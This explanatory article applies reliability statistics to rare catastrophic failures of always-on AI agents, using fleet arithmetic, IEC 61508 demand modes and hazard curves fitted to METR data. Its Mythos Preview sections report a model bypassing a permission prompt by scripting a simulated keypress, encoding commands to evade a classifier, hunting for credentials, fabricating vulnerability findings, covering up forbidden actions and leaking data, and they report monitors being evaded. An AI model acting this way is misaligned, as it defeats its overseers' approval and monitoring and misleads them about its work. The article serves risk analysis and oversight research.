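# How Running AI Agents Around the Clock Changes the Statistics of Rare Failures

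## Always-on agents and the arithmetic of rare failures

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run code, operate a browser or send messages. Most agents start when a person gives them a task and stop when they finish it. An always-on agent keeps running and can act without a new request from a person.

The difference matters for safety partly because an agent that runs all day has far more opportunities to make a rare mistake than one that runs for a few minutes, even if the chance of a mistake in any given minute is the same. Across a large fleet, a mistake so rare that no single owner should expect to see it can happen every few weeks. Reliability engineers, who study how often machines and software break down, have a few short formulas for estimating how often such mistakes will happen.

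### What changed in 2026

In August and September 2026, three large companies launched always-on agents for ordinary customers: xAI's Grok Bot, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that holds both the agent and the user's data, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*. Once a user states a goal, Muse makes a plan and works through it, opening a browser, filling in forms and negotiating for the user. Each Dot works on a separate cloud computer with its own browser and can connect to over 4,000 apps through plugins, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. Both products can access a user's emails, logins and calendar, as Parvez (2026) noted in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*.

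OpenAI's earlier product, ChatGPT Work, could already spend hours on an assignment after a user handed it over. Dots add continuous monitoring, so an outside event can also start the work, possibly while the user is asleep. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot detects an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another, it finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

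OpenAI limits what a Dot can do on its own. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that a Dot's unsolicited background research uses read-only tools, which cannot send messages or alter connected apps. It also reports that purchases need the user's approval and that users must change passwords themselves. So a Dot is much less dangerous in some hours than in others.

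The calculations below use a fleet of one million agents, which is about the size of one existing product. Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users in early November, according to *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026). OpenAI at first sold Dots to individuals only on its $100-a-month plan, then extended it to the $20 plan on December 2, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026).

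### Two meanings of "always-on"

Companies mostly use "always-on" to mean running without pause. OpenAI describes Dots as working around the clock, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has written that everyone's agent "will work 24/7 on your behalf". Taken literally, that is 8,760 hours a year for each agent.

Real agents probably run for less than twenty-four hours a day, because running them costs money. xAI tightened Grok Bot's weekly limit on tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, after Elon Musk found the cost of serving it "unsustainably high relative to revenue", as Wright (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Needs to Save Money on Grok*. OpenAI's head of consumer products called the abilities of Dots "compute-heavy". An agent can also be on but do very little, as when it spends the night waiting for an email. But costs are falling. According to Forlini, OpenAI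 puts the cost of its GPT-6.2 Sol model at about a seventh of the earlier GPT-6 Astra's on the more challenging everyday tasks, and lower costs remove one of the main reasons to ration running time. Twenty-four hours a day is best read as an upper limit that these products are moving toward.

Researchers also use "always-on" in another sense. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, calls an agent always-on if its behaviour depends on state it built up before the current task, whether or not it runs continuously. State here means any stored information that carries over, including memories, permissions, login credentials, lists of open commitments and the conditions that trigger an action. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same shift, from one-off tool use to agents with a lasting workspace of files,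 terminals, browsers and permissions.

Ding and colleagues contrast this with the episodic agent, which takes a task, acts, and then resets. A designer can assess the safety of an episodic agent one task at a time. If the current prompt is clean and the current actions are authorised, earlier tasks cannot make them unsafe. This reasoning fails when an agent keeps state, because stored state can authorise later actions. A stored credential can give access long after the user meant it to lapse. An attacker can plant text in an agent's memory during an ordinary session, and the text can take effect long after the attacker has gone. Filtering the current prompt does not stop this, because the harmful text is already in memory.

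An agent can have either property without the other. A customer-support agent that carries a case across many short sessions keeps state but may run for only minutes a day, while a monitoring agent that wipes its memory every hour runs constantly and keeps almost nothing. Dots and Muse have both properties, which affect the statistics differently. Running without pause adds hours in which a failure can occur, while keeping state makes those hours dependent on one another, so a mistake in March can cause a failure in June. Ding and colleagues call the second change qualitative rather than quantitative, and they are right that no count of hours captures it, though any estimate still has to start with that count.

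### How long agents ran before

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides a baseline for the older way of working. It measured interactive use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by timing each turn from when the agent starts working to when it stops because it has finished, has a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the preceding months. Only the longest turns became longer. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

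An agent that runs for a full day runs as long as 1,920 median turns combined, or 32 of the 45-minute turns that were one in a thousand at the time.

Anthropic points out that turn length is an imperfect measure of how much an agent does. A more capable model can finish the same work sooner, and an agent that splits a job among several helpers working in parallel takes less time without doing less. Anthropic's next study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), counted actions. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt set off around 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. By then, users were spending an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code.

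The June study leaves out non-interactive use, in which no person is taking turns with the agent, and Anthropic calls that "a substantial share of activity". This is the use most like an always-on agent, so the best public measurements leave out the most relevant case. A newer figure from *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) gives a hint. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation had 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours to a workday. If an agent-workday means eight hours of running, that comes to almost 25 hours of agent activity for each day a researcher works, or roughly one agent running around the clock per person.

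### Catastrophic failure, exposure and failure rate

Agents often fail to complete tasks. For example, a Dot might look for a cheaper internet contract and miss the best one, which costs the user a few dollars. A catastrophic failure is an action whose harm is both severe and irreversible. TechSpot describes an incident in which Muse gave a user's home address, without permission, to a person on Facebook Marketplace and invited that person over. The disclosure can't be undone, but whether the harm was severe depends on who that person was.

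Exposure is the total amount of operation during which a failure could occur. Its unit can be a request, an action or an agent-hour (one agent running for one hour). A fleet of 1,000 agents accumulates 1,000 agent-hours every hour. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per agent-hour, so multiplying it by the exposure gives the expected total.

Anthropic examined a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from customers building on its models and found that 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Claude classified each call separately, so the classifications may miss harm that builds up over several calls that each look harmless. The 0.8% is also not a failure rate, since most emails to customers do no damage. The formulas still apply to it because they work for any rare event.

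### From one action to many

Suppose each action has probability p of being irreversible, and that the actions are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds for another. A single action is then reversible with probability 1 − p. Independence allows the probabilities to be multiplied, so n actions in a row are all reversible with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them is irreversible is whatever remains:

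1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.008 and ten actions, this gives 7.7%, whereas adding 0.8% ten times gives 8%. Adding overstates the probability because it counts cases with two irreversible actions twice. For 100 actions, adding gives 80%, but the true figure is 55%.

When p is very small and n very large, a second form is easier to handle. The natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p (for p = 0.008 it is −0.00803), so (1 − p)ⁿ is close to exp(−np), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The chance of at least one event is then approximately

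1 − exp(−np)

In this form, the risk depends only on np, the expected number of events. A million trials at one in a million carry the same risk as a thousand trials at one in a thousand.

| Actions (n) | Expected number of irreversible actions (np) | Chance of at least one, exact | Chance of at least one, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.80% | 0.80% |
| 10 | 0.08 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 55.2% | 55.1% |
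| 1,000 | 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

When np is well below 1, the chance of at least one event is nearly equal to np, so doubling the exposure nearly doubles the risk. Once np passes about 1, the chance levels off near certainty and stops being informative. The expected number of events, np, is then more useful.

The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count. Take exactly k events in n trials. There are about nᵏ/k! ways to choose which k trials they fall on, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. Any one of those choices has probability of about pᵏ × exp(−np), since k trials must produce the event and all the rest must not. Multiplying the two, and writing m for np, gives

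probability of exactly k events = exp(−m) × mᵏ / k!

If each of 100 actions has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the expected number of irreversible actions, m, is 0.8. The chance of no irreversible action is 45%, of exactly one 36%, of two 14%, and of three or more 5%. Counts typically differ from m by about its square root, so an expected count of 9 will often turn out to be 6 or 12.

In practice, some agents take far more irreversible actions than others, although the calculation treats these actions as evenly spread. For example, an agent that answers customers sends emails all day, while one that edits code rarely sends any.

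The argument applies to continuous running time as well as separate trials. The time can be divided into very short slices, each with a tiny chance of failure, and the approximation becomes exact as the slices shrink. The expected number of failures, m, is then the failure rate multiplied by the number of agent-hours.

### One million agents

A fleet of one million agents running 24 hours a day accumulates 8.76 billion agent-hours in a year (1,000,000 × 24 × 365). If people instead use each agent for 20 minutes a day, about 27 turns of the median length in Claude Code, the total is about 122 million agent-hours, 72 times fewer. This example assumes one catastrophic failure per billion agent-hours, a round number chosen for illustration, because nobody has measured the actual rate. The middle row of the table uses the 20 hours a week that Claude Code's users spend with the tool. Those are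 the person's hours rather than the agent's, so the row only roughly represents heavy interactive use.

| Use of each agent | Agent-hours a year | Expected failures a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours a day | 8.76 billion | 8.8 | 99.98% | 42 days |
| 20 hours a week | 1.04 billion | 1.0 | 65% | 350 days |
| 20 minutes a day | 122 million | 0.12 | 11% | 8.2 years |

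The agents are equally reliable in all three rows. At 20 minutes a day, the fleet's operator has an 89% chance of a year without a catastrophic failure, and could easily conclude that the agents do not fail in this way. If it then runs them all day, it should expect the first failure within about six weeks. To keep the expected number of failures at 0.12 a year, it would have to cut the failure rate by the same factor of 72, to one per 72 billion agent-hours. The factor is smaller if the agents already run for longer, and for people who use one 20 hours a week, running it around the clock multiplies exposure by only 8.4.

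An individual owner's agent, running all year, has about a 1 in 114,000 chance of a catastrophic failure, which most people would accept without hesitation. But the fleet as a whole has only about a 1 in 6,400 chance of getting through the year without such a failure, and in roughly 94 years out of 100 it would have between 4 and 14.

These figures assume a constant failure rate, equal risk in every hour, and independence between failures. All three assumptions are doubtful. An hour of read-only research is safer than an hour of sending invoices, the rate may drift as a run goes on, and a million agents built on the same model may all fail from the same cause. The expected count is the same whether or not failures are independent, because averages add up either way, but the probability of any particular count does depend on independence. An average of 8.8 failures a year could mean about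 one every six weeks, or none for ten years and then 88 on the same afternoon.

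## What counts as an opportunity to fail

Hours are a convenient unit of exposure because they are easy to measure, but agents fail by doing something, so their failure rate per hour depends on how much they do in an hour. An agent that spends the night waiting for an email accumulates as many agent-hours as one that spends it sending invoices, but it has fewer opportunities to fail.

### Requests, actions, tasks and hours

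Four units of exposure are in common use, and each leaves something out.

| Unit | Meaning | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Request | One message that sets an agent to work | Work that an agent starts without a request |
| Action | One step, such as a tool call | Harm that builds up over several steps that each look harmless |
| Task | One whole job, from goal to result | Jobs with no end, such as watching an inbox |
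| Agent-hour | One agent running for one hour | How busy the agent is |

Multiplication converts any of the first three into the last:

failure rate per hour = opportunities per hour × probability of failure per opportunity

If an agent takes 100 actions an hour and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, it will fail on average once every 10,000 agent-hours. At the same pace, keeping to the million-agent example's rate of one catastrophic failure per billion agent-hours would require no more than one such failure per 100 billion actions.

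The choice of unit can change which of two agents looks safer. Suppose a slow agent takes 10 actions an hour, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, and a fast agent takes 1,000 an hour, each with a one-in-ten-million chance. The fast agent is ten times safer per action, and also ten times safer per task if a task takes 200 actions. But it is ten times more dangerous per hour, because it takes a hundred times as many actions. An owner with a single task should choose the fast agent, which will finish and stop after 12 minutes. The hourly rate matters more for an owner who plans to leave the agent running and let it find more work.

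Software engineers have long converted between failure rates per trial and per hour. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) point out in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that control software which seems to run continuously takes a reading, reacts and repeats, typically hundreds of times a second. Each repetition is a separate trial, so the number of trials per hour links the two rates.

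Inputs can be treated as repeated trials only under strict conditions. The software's output must depend only on its current input, the probability of failure must stay constant, and future inputs must follow the same distribution as past ones. If the software carries state from one input to the next, everything between one reset and the next counts as a single long input. In one example, a client has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system. The only plausible trial in that case is a complete run from start-up to shut-down, and hardly any such run will ever repeat exactly. By the same reasoning, an always-on agent that never clears its memory has not yet completed one trial.

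This objection does not invalidate the expected number of failures, because calculating it requires only the average probability of failure per opportunity. But it isn't safe to apply an average measured in one setting to another where the agent has different memories, permissions or work.

Calendar time is a worse measure than any of the four units unless we also know how many agents were running and what they were doing. Before Anthropic let its staff use Claude Mythos Preview as a coding agent, a small group tested it for 24 hours. The most concerning behaviours appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Part of Anthropic's explanation is that many of the worst behaviours are rare, so testers need many transcripts to find one, and that a small group puts the model in fewer kinds of situation than a whole company does.

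### Once a year or all the time

Engineers who protect chemical plants and machinery face the same choice of unit. Under IEC 61508, the international standard for safety systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts, the choice depends on how often a system has to act. Brown (2000), in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems*, gives an example of each extreme. A pressure trip closes a feed valve when the pressure in a vessel passes a set limit, and may not have to act for years. A temperature control loop works continuously to keep a process below a maximum temperature.

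A demand is an event that requires a safety system to respond. A system is in low-demand mode if demands come no more than once a year, and in high-demand mode if they come more often. In continuous mode, the system keeps the process safe as part of normal operation. According to the testing company Intertek (2026), engineers typically rate low-demand systems by their average probability of dangerous failure on demand, and high-demand and continuous systems by their average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

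The split exists because the two kinds of failure do harm differently. A pressure trip that has seized up is harmless until the pressure rises, but the fault can stay hidden for months. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that engineers then want to know the chance that the system has already failed when a demand arrives. If a control loop fails, an accident may follow directly, so they want to know how often it fails.

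Both scales have four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the most demanding. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, set them side by side:

| Safety integrity level | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 |
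| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 |

The ratio of 10,000 is close to the number of hours in a year, 8,760. A system at the upper limit of level 3 fails on one demand in 1,000. With one demand a year, it fails on average once in 1,000 years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, which is close to the level 3 limit on the hourly scale. The chipmaker Analog Devices' *Hardware Reliability Metrics* also notes that the scales match at one demand a year if a year is rounded to 10,000 hours.

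The two scales match only at that demand rate. If the same system has to act 100 times a year, it fails about once in ten years, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, and just misses even the lowest level on the hourly scale. Lundteigen and colleagues work through a real design in which a valve must open to release gas from a drum so that the gas can be burned. To keep accidents equally rare when demands rise from 2 to 20 a year, engineers must cut the probability of failure on demand from 5 in 1,000 to 5 in 10,000. This moves the requirement from level 2 to level 3, even though the permitted number of failures per hour does not change.

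For hardware, the multiplication stops working once demands become frequent enough. Analog Devices notes that accidents can never be more frequent than failures of the safety system. If a valve seizes once in ten years and someone repairs it after each accident, it causes at most one accident in ten years, no matter how often the pressure rises. Software has no such limit. It does not wear out, and in Ladkin and Littlewood's account, it fails when it receives an input that it handles wrongly. Any new input could be one of these, so the multiplication still works for an agent that keeps encountering new situations.

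An agent that takes 100 actions an hour takes 876,000 a year, far above the once-a-year line. But the integrity levels rate systems that protect against a hazard, and an agent is more often the source of one. Its nearest equivalent is the ordinary control system that runs a plant. According to both Brown and HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, engineers may not claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for such a system unless they design it to the standard. At that limit, a million agents would have ten dangerous failures every hour, and something else would have to stop those failures from causing harm, such as a monitor or a screen that asks the user to approve a purchase. Those protections also have to act much more than once a year, so a low failure rate per demand is not enough to show that they are adequate.

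### "Running all day multiplies risk"

The claim that an agent running all day is proportionally more dangerous has four premises:

1. The agent runs for many more hours than before.
2. It has as many opportunities to fail in an average hour as before.
3. Each opportunity is as likely to produce a failure as before.
4. People and monitors stop the same share of failures before they do harm.

If all four hold, the expected number of harmful failures grows in proportion to the hours. If some do not, the growth is a product of four factors:

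growth in harmful failures = growth in hours × growth in opportunities per hour × growth in probability per opportunity × growth in the share of failures that nobody stops

Running an agent for 24 hours a day instead of 20 minutes multiplies its hours by 72. The other factors differ between kinds of agent and may be above or below 1. The baseline for each case below is an agent that someone uses for 20 minutes a day at 100 actions an hour, or about 33 actions a day.

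An agent might do those 33 actions and then wait, checking for new messages twice an hour. The checks add 47 actions a day, so the total rises 2.4-fold rather than 72-fold. If a check can only read, and so is a tenth as likely to cause a failure as an ordinary action, risk rises by only 14%. The premise about opportunities per hour is far from true here, and the premise about probability is also false.

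An agent can also fail in a different way while it waits, much like the seized pressure trip. Suppose its login to a bank account lapses at random about once every 1,000 hours, and nobody notices until the next check. If the owner checks weekly, a lapsed login goes unnoticed for half a week on average, so the agent is unable to respond about 8% of the time. With daily checks, the figure is about 1%. A missed message is usually a failure to complete a task rather than a catastrophic failure, so it belongs in a separate count and is better measured by probability of failure on demand.

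An agent that wakes on a schedule may be "on" all day but run for very little of it. One that wakes for a minute every hour runs for 24 minutes a day. If its owner shortens the interval to five minutes, it wakes 288 times a day instead of 24. It then has 12 times as many opportunities to fail, although the owner would call it always-on in both cases. The right unit here is therefore the wake-up. Wake-ups also come closest to meeting Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions, provided that the agent starts from the same state each time. If it starts by reading notes from its previous wake-up, a mistake in those notes can affect every later one.

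An agent can spend hours trying to get past an obstacle. Anthropic reported that in training, Claude Mythos Preview sometimes retried a failed action hundreds of times despite mounting evidence that it could not succeed. For a conventional program that always gives the same output for the same input, 400 identical attempts count as one opportunity to fail. A language model usually varies its output, and each failed attempt adds to the text it works from, so repeated attempts can lead it to try something different.

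In Anthropic's monitoring, the model tried to bypass restrictions most often when it lacked the access a task required, or when an outage or bug blocked it. When it had no credentials for Slack or GitHub, it sometimes searched for them in the resources it could reach. When an outage disabled a classifier that had to approve its commands, it sometimes tried, without success, to get around the block by encoding them. An hour spent against an obstacle can therefore be riskier than an ordinary one even if the agent takes no more actions in it. If an agent spends one hour in ten against an obstacle, and its actions in that hour are 20 times as likely to cause a failure, the average probability of failure rises 2.9-fold. Running the agent for 72 times as many hours then multiplies the risk by 209, or by more if persistence makes each further attempt riskier.

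Agent-hours are harder to count when an agent starts subagents, which are helper agents that do part of its work. An agent that runs ten subagents for an hour accumulates eleven agent-hours in one hour of clock time, so counting only the main agent would understate exposure 11-fold. But if the subagents divide up a fixed job, the job finishes sooner and the number of actions may hardly change. A main agent can also catch its subagents' mistakes. Anthropic received scattered reports from its staff that Mythos Preview had followed up on subagents' wrong conclusions that would have caused problems for earlier models.

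Subagents can also weaken the checks on an agent. After an earlier version of Mythos Preview was blocked from using a setting that would have skipped permission prompts, it started another agent with the default permissions. It then wrote a script that simulated a keypress to approve the new agent's command when the prompt appeared. The owner's approval step was still in place, but no person took part in it.

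### Idle hours and absent people

A common objection to the whole argument is that most of an always-on agent's hours are idle, and idle hours add little risk. The case of the waiting agent supports this objection, which correctly criticizes multiplying by 72 without looking at what the agent does. A fleet that mostly waits could have a few times the risk of the same fleet in interactive use, or barely more.

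The objection is weaker when applied to future agents. Companies sell always-on agents by promising that they will find useful work without waiting for a request. When a Dot notices that a television has become cheaper and prepares a refund request, it creates a task that nobody would have given an ordinary chatbot, along with new opportunities to make a mistake. As agents get better at finding such work, they spend less time idle, so the share of idle time in a new product is poor evidence about the share a year later.

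Quiet hours may also have less supervision. Someone who uses an agent for 20 minutes can watch and interrupt it, but most people will not do this at three in the morning. In plants where safety depends on an operator's response, HSE treats the operator as part of the safety system. For a well-designed system, it usually assumes that the operator fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten. The lowest failure rate it considers achievable, with exceptional care over training and alarms, is about one in 100.

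Suppose the waiting agent's user stops nine out of ten bad actions, the usual figure, during the 20 attended minutes and none during the rest of the day. The 33 attended actions then carry as much risk as 3.3 unattended ones, while the 47 unattended checks count in full. Adding the checks therefore raises risk 15-fold, compared with 2.4-fold if the user stopped nothing. If the checks are read-only and a tenth as likely to fail, they raise risk 2.4-fold, compared with 14%.

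A person at home probably stops fewer than nine in ten mistakes, since they are not a trained operator answering an alarm. The fewer mistakes the user stopped, the less risk is added by leaving the agent alone. Some checks also remain overnight, since a Dot still needs approval for purchases. The 15-fold figure is therefore an illustration rather than an estimate, but it shows that counting actions alone can miss most of the change in risk.

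A safer model does not necessarily reverse this. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as the company's best-aligned model to date, but probably also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compares it to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but is hired for harder climbs. Because the model was more reliable, staff used it more widely, often with more access and less frequent human involvement. In the formula, the probability per opportunity fell while the other factors rose.

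### Converting a published rate

Mythos Preview is also one of the few models with published failure rates from real use. Anthropic reports these rates per completion. A completion is a single model output, such as some reasoning followed by a tool call, and an agent typically produces one at each step.

Automated monitoring of Anthropic's internal use found clearly dishonest behaviour in less than 0.0002% of completions, and only in earlier versions of the model. For example, when staff asked for a search for software vulnerabilities, those versions occasionally inserted some and presented them as already there. Anthropic gives the same figure for unauthorised data transfer, which also occurred in the final model. The model very occasionally used services that put confidential information on public web pages in order to show it to colleagues.

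A rate of 0.0002% is 2 in a million. Anthropic does not give the number of completions per hour, so the conversion needs an assumption. At 100 an hour, the ceiling for each of these behaviours is 2 in 10,000 agent-hours, or about 1.8 a year for one agent running around the clock. The result scales directly with the assumption:

| Behaviour | Published ceiling per completion | At 10 completions an hour | At 100 an hour | At 1,000 an hour |
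|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dishonesty (earlier versions); unauthorised data transfer | 0.0002% | 2 in 100,000 agent-hours | 2 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Attempts to bypass restrictions; subagents with looser permissions than the user likely intended | 0.01% | 1 in 1,000 agent-hours | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

These rates include failures that are not catastrophic. For example, a confidential page that no outsider opens does no lasting harm. At the 100-an-hour ceiling, data transfers would cause no more than one catastrophe per billion agent-hours only if at most one transfer in 200,000 did severe and irreversible damage. Anthropic added safeguards against such transfers after finding them, so the rate may have fallen.

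The true rates could also be above the ceilings, which apply only to what the monitoring detected. Anthropic used another model, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the completions, and the monitoring covered most but not all of the company's agent use. In a test on artificial examples of misaligned reasoning, the monitor that reads single completions flagged 72%. If it caught the same share of real cases, the ceiling of 2 in 10,000 would become 2.8 in 10,000. The share could be much lower for a model that was trying to avoid detection. A staff member of METR, an independent evaluator, devised an attack strategy that almost always evaded a second monitor, which reads prompts as well as completions.

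Other rates for the same model use different units. During training, the model got around network restrictions in about 0.01% of episodes, where an episode is one attempt at a training task. The 0.01% ceiling for bypass attempts in internal use is a share of completions. If an episode has 200 completions, and each episode with a successful bypass has only one, the training rate is 0.00005% of completions, 200 times lower than the ceiling. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that in less than 0.001% of "interactions", which might be single exchanges or whole sessions, earlier versions covered up actions that they seemed to recognise as forbidden.

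Anthropic still uses the completion as a unit in its later system card for Mythos 5.1, which puts some unwanted behaviours at fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If Anthropic also published the number of completions per agent-hour, outsiders could replace the assumed 100 with a measurement.

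## Whether the failure rate stays constant as an agent keeps running

The million-agent example assumes that an agent is as likely to fail in its first hour as in its five-thousandth. If that is wrong, predicting the number of failures requires knowing how long each agent has been running as well as the total number of agent-hours.

### Constant, falling and rising hazard

The hazard is the failure rate at a given moment of a run, given that no failure has happened yet. Adding up the hazard from the start of a run to time t gives the accumulated hazard, H(t). The chance of getting that far without a failure is

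S(t) = exp(−H(t))

If the hazard is constant, H(t) is simply the failure rate multiplied by the hours, and S(t) is an exponential curve. The Weibull curve is a common generalisation with one extra parameter, the shape k:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here s is a length of time that sets how soon failures tend to come. The hazard at time t is proportional to tᵏ⁻¹, where k is the shape, so it stays constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Each time the running time doubles, the hazard doubles if k is 2 and drops by about a quarter if k is 0.6.

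Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in its first hour. A developer who runs 1,000 one-hour tests, starting afresh each time, has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. A single agent that runs for 1,000 hours accumulates the same 1,000 agent-hours, but its chance of failing may be very different:

| Shape | Hazard | Chance of a failure in 1,000 one-hour tests | Chance of a failure in one 1,000-hour run |
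|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Falling | 1.0% | 0.06% |
| 1 | Constant | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | Rising | 1.0% | 99.995% |

The 1,000 tests each cover only an agent's first hour of running, so they can represent a long run only if the hazard is the same in every hour.

The age of a fleet matters for the same reason. The oldest always-on agents for ordinary customers have been running for only about four months. If the hazard is constant, agents that keep running should have twice as many failures in the next eight months as in the first four. With a shape parameter of 2, they would have eight times as many as in the first four months, and with a shape parameter of 0.6, they would have slightly fewer than in the first four months.

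### A half-life for AI agents

Most of the argument about which shape is right has used data from METR, which gives agents tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and similar fields and records how long each task takes a human. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's chance of failing is the same for each minute the task would take a human. The 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, is then a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's work and an equally long task on Tuesday. Ord attributed this to long tasks consisting of many steps, all of which the agent has to get past.

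The constant-hazard model fitted roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is close enough given the noise in the data. The model fitted human performance less well. Humans succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard implies 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded on more than 20% of tasks of that length.

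Gus Hamilton then fitted Weibull curves to the same data. He found shape parameters below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for humans. These results persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

For a given 50% horizon, an agent is more likely to finish long tasks if its hazard falls over time than if it stays constant, but the tasks it can complete with very high reliability are shorter. For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour has a 6% chance of completing a four-hour task if its hazard is constant and a 20% chance if its hazard falls with a shape parameter of 0.6. Its 99% horizon, the task length at which it fails once in a hundred attempts, is 52 seconds with the constant hazard and 3 seconds with the falling one.

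METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". The curves agree near 50%, where there is plenty of data, but differ widely where failures are rare. Estimates of rare failures made by extending these curves therefore depend mostly on which curve is used.

### Easy tasks mixed with hard ones

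A falling hazard across many tasks does not show that the hazard falls within any of them. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 1 per hour. Someone who sees only the overall success rate gets the last column:

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success | Apparent hazard per hour |
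|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.55 |
| 1 hour | 90% | 37% | 64% | 0.36 |
| 2 hours | 82% | 14% | 48% | 0.23 |
| 4 hours | 67% | 2% | 34% | 0.12 |
| 8 hours | 45% | 0.03% | 22% | 0.10 |

The apparent hazard falls more than fivefold, although each task's hazard stays constant. At eight hours, nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks, so the average hazard almost entirely reflects those tasks.

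Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that no fit to such curves can rule it out. The proof uses a theorem of Bernstein's, which says that a curve is a weighted average of exponential curves if it starts at 1, falls ever more slowly, and has higher derivatives that keep alternating in sign. Weibull curves with a shape of 1 or less meet these conditions, and so do METR's log-logistic curves unless they are too steep. Each of them could therefore come from a collection of tasks that each have a constant hazard.

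They could even come from tasks with rising hazards. Zhao's model gives all tasks the same Weibull shape but lets their difficulty vary. In that model, a fitted shape of 0.6 shows only that the true shape within each task is at least 0.6.

### Running the same task twice

Running an agent several times on each task can help distinguish the two explanations. If tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, the agent will tend to succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. If they are all equally hard, its successes will be spread randomly across them.

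In the example above, the agent succeeds on 48% of two-hour tasks. If those tasks were all equally hard, two runs of the same task would both succeed 23% of the time. Because the example mixes easy and hard tasks, both runs succeed 34% of the time.

That 34% is also the success rate of a single run on a four-hour task, and Zhao's test relies on this match. If the hazard is constant, two two-hour runs accumulate the same total hazard as one four-hour run. A single run reaches that total before four hours if the hazard rises during the run, and after four hours if it falls. The test finds the task length at which one run succeeds as often as two runs of the original length both succeed. That length divided by the original is 2^(1/k), where k is the shape parameter, so the ratio is 2 for a constant hazard, 1.4 for a shape of 2 and 3.2 for a shape of 0.6.

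Zhao applied the test to two METR data releases, with 170 and 228 tasks and tens of thousands of runs. No model's 95% interval was entirely within the range that indicates a falling hazard. In the older release, the intervals calculated from runs in different batches were entirely within the range that indicates a rising hazard for all five leading models. GPT-5's ratio, for example, was 1.23, with an interval of 1.09 to 1.45. The results from the newer release were less clear. They indicated a rising hazard for three of the five leading models that could be tested in this way, but for none of ten models when Zhao used all pairs of runs and kept only tasks with measured rather than estimated human times.

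These results depend on assumptions that the data cannot check:

- Runs of a task in different batches are independent of each other.
- Long tasks vary in difficulty as much as short ones do.
- The number of times METR ran a task does not distort the mix of easy and hard tasks.
- The overall success rate follows a log-logistic curve.

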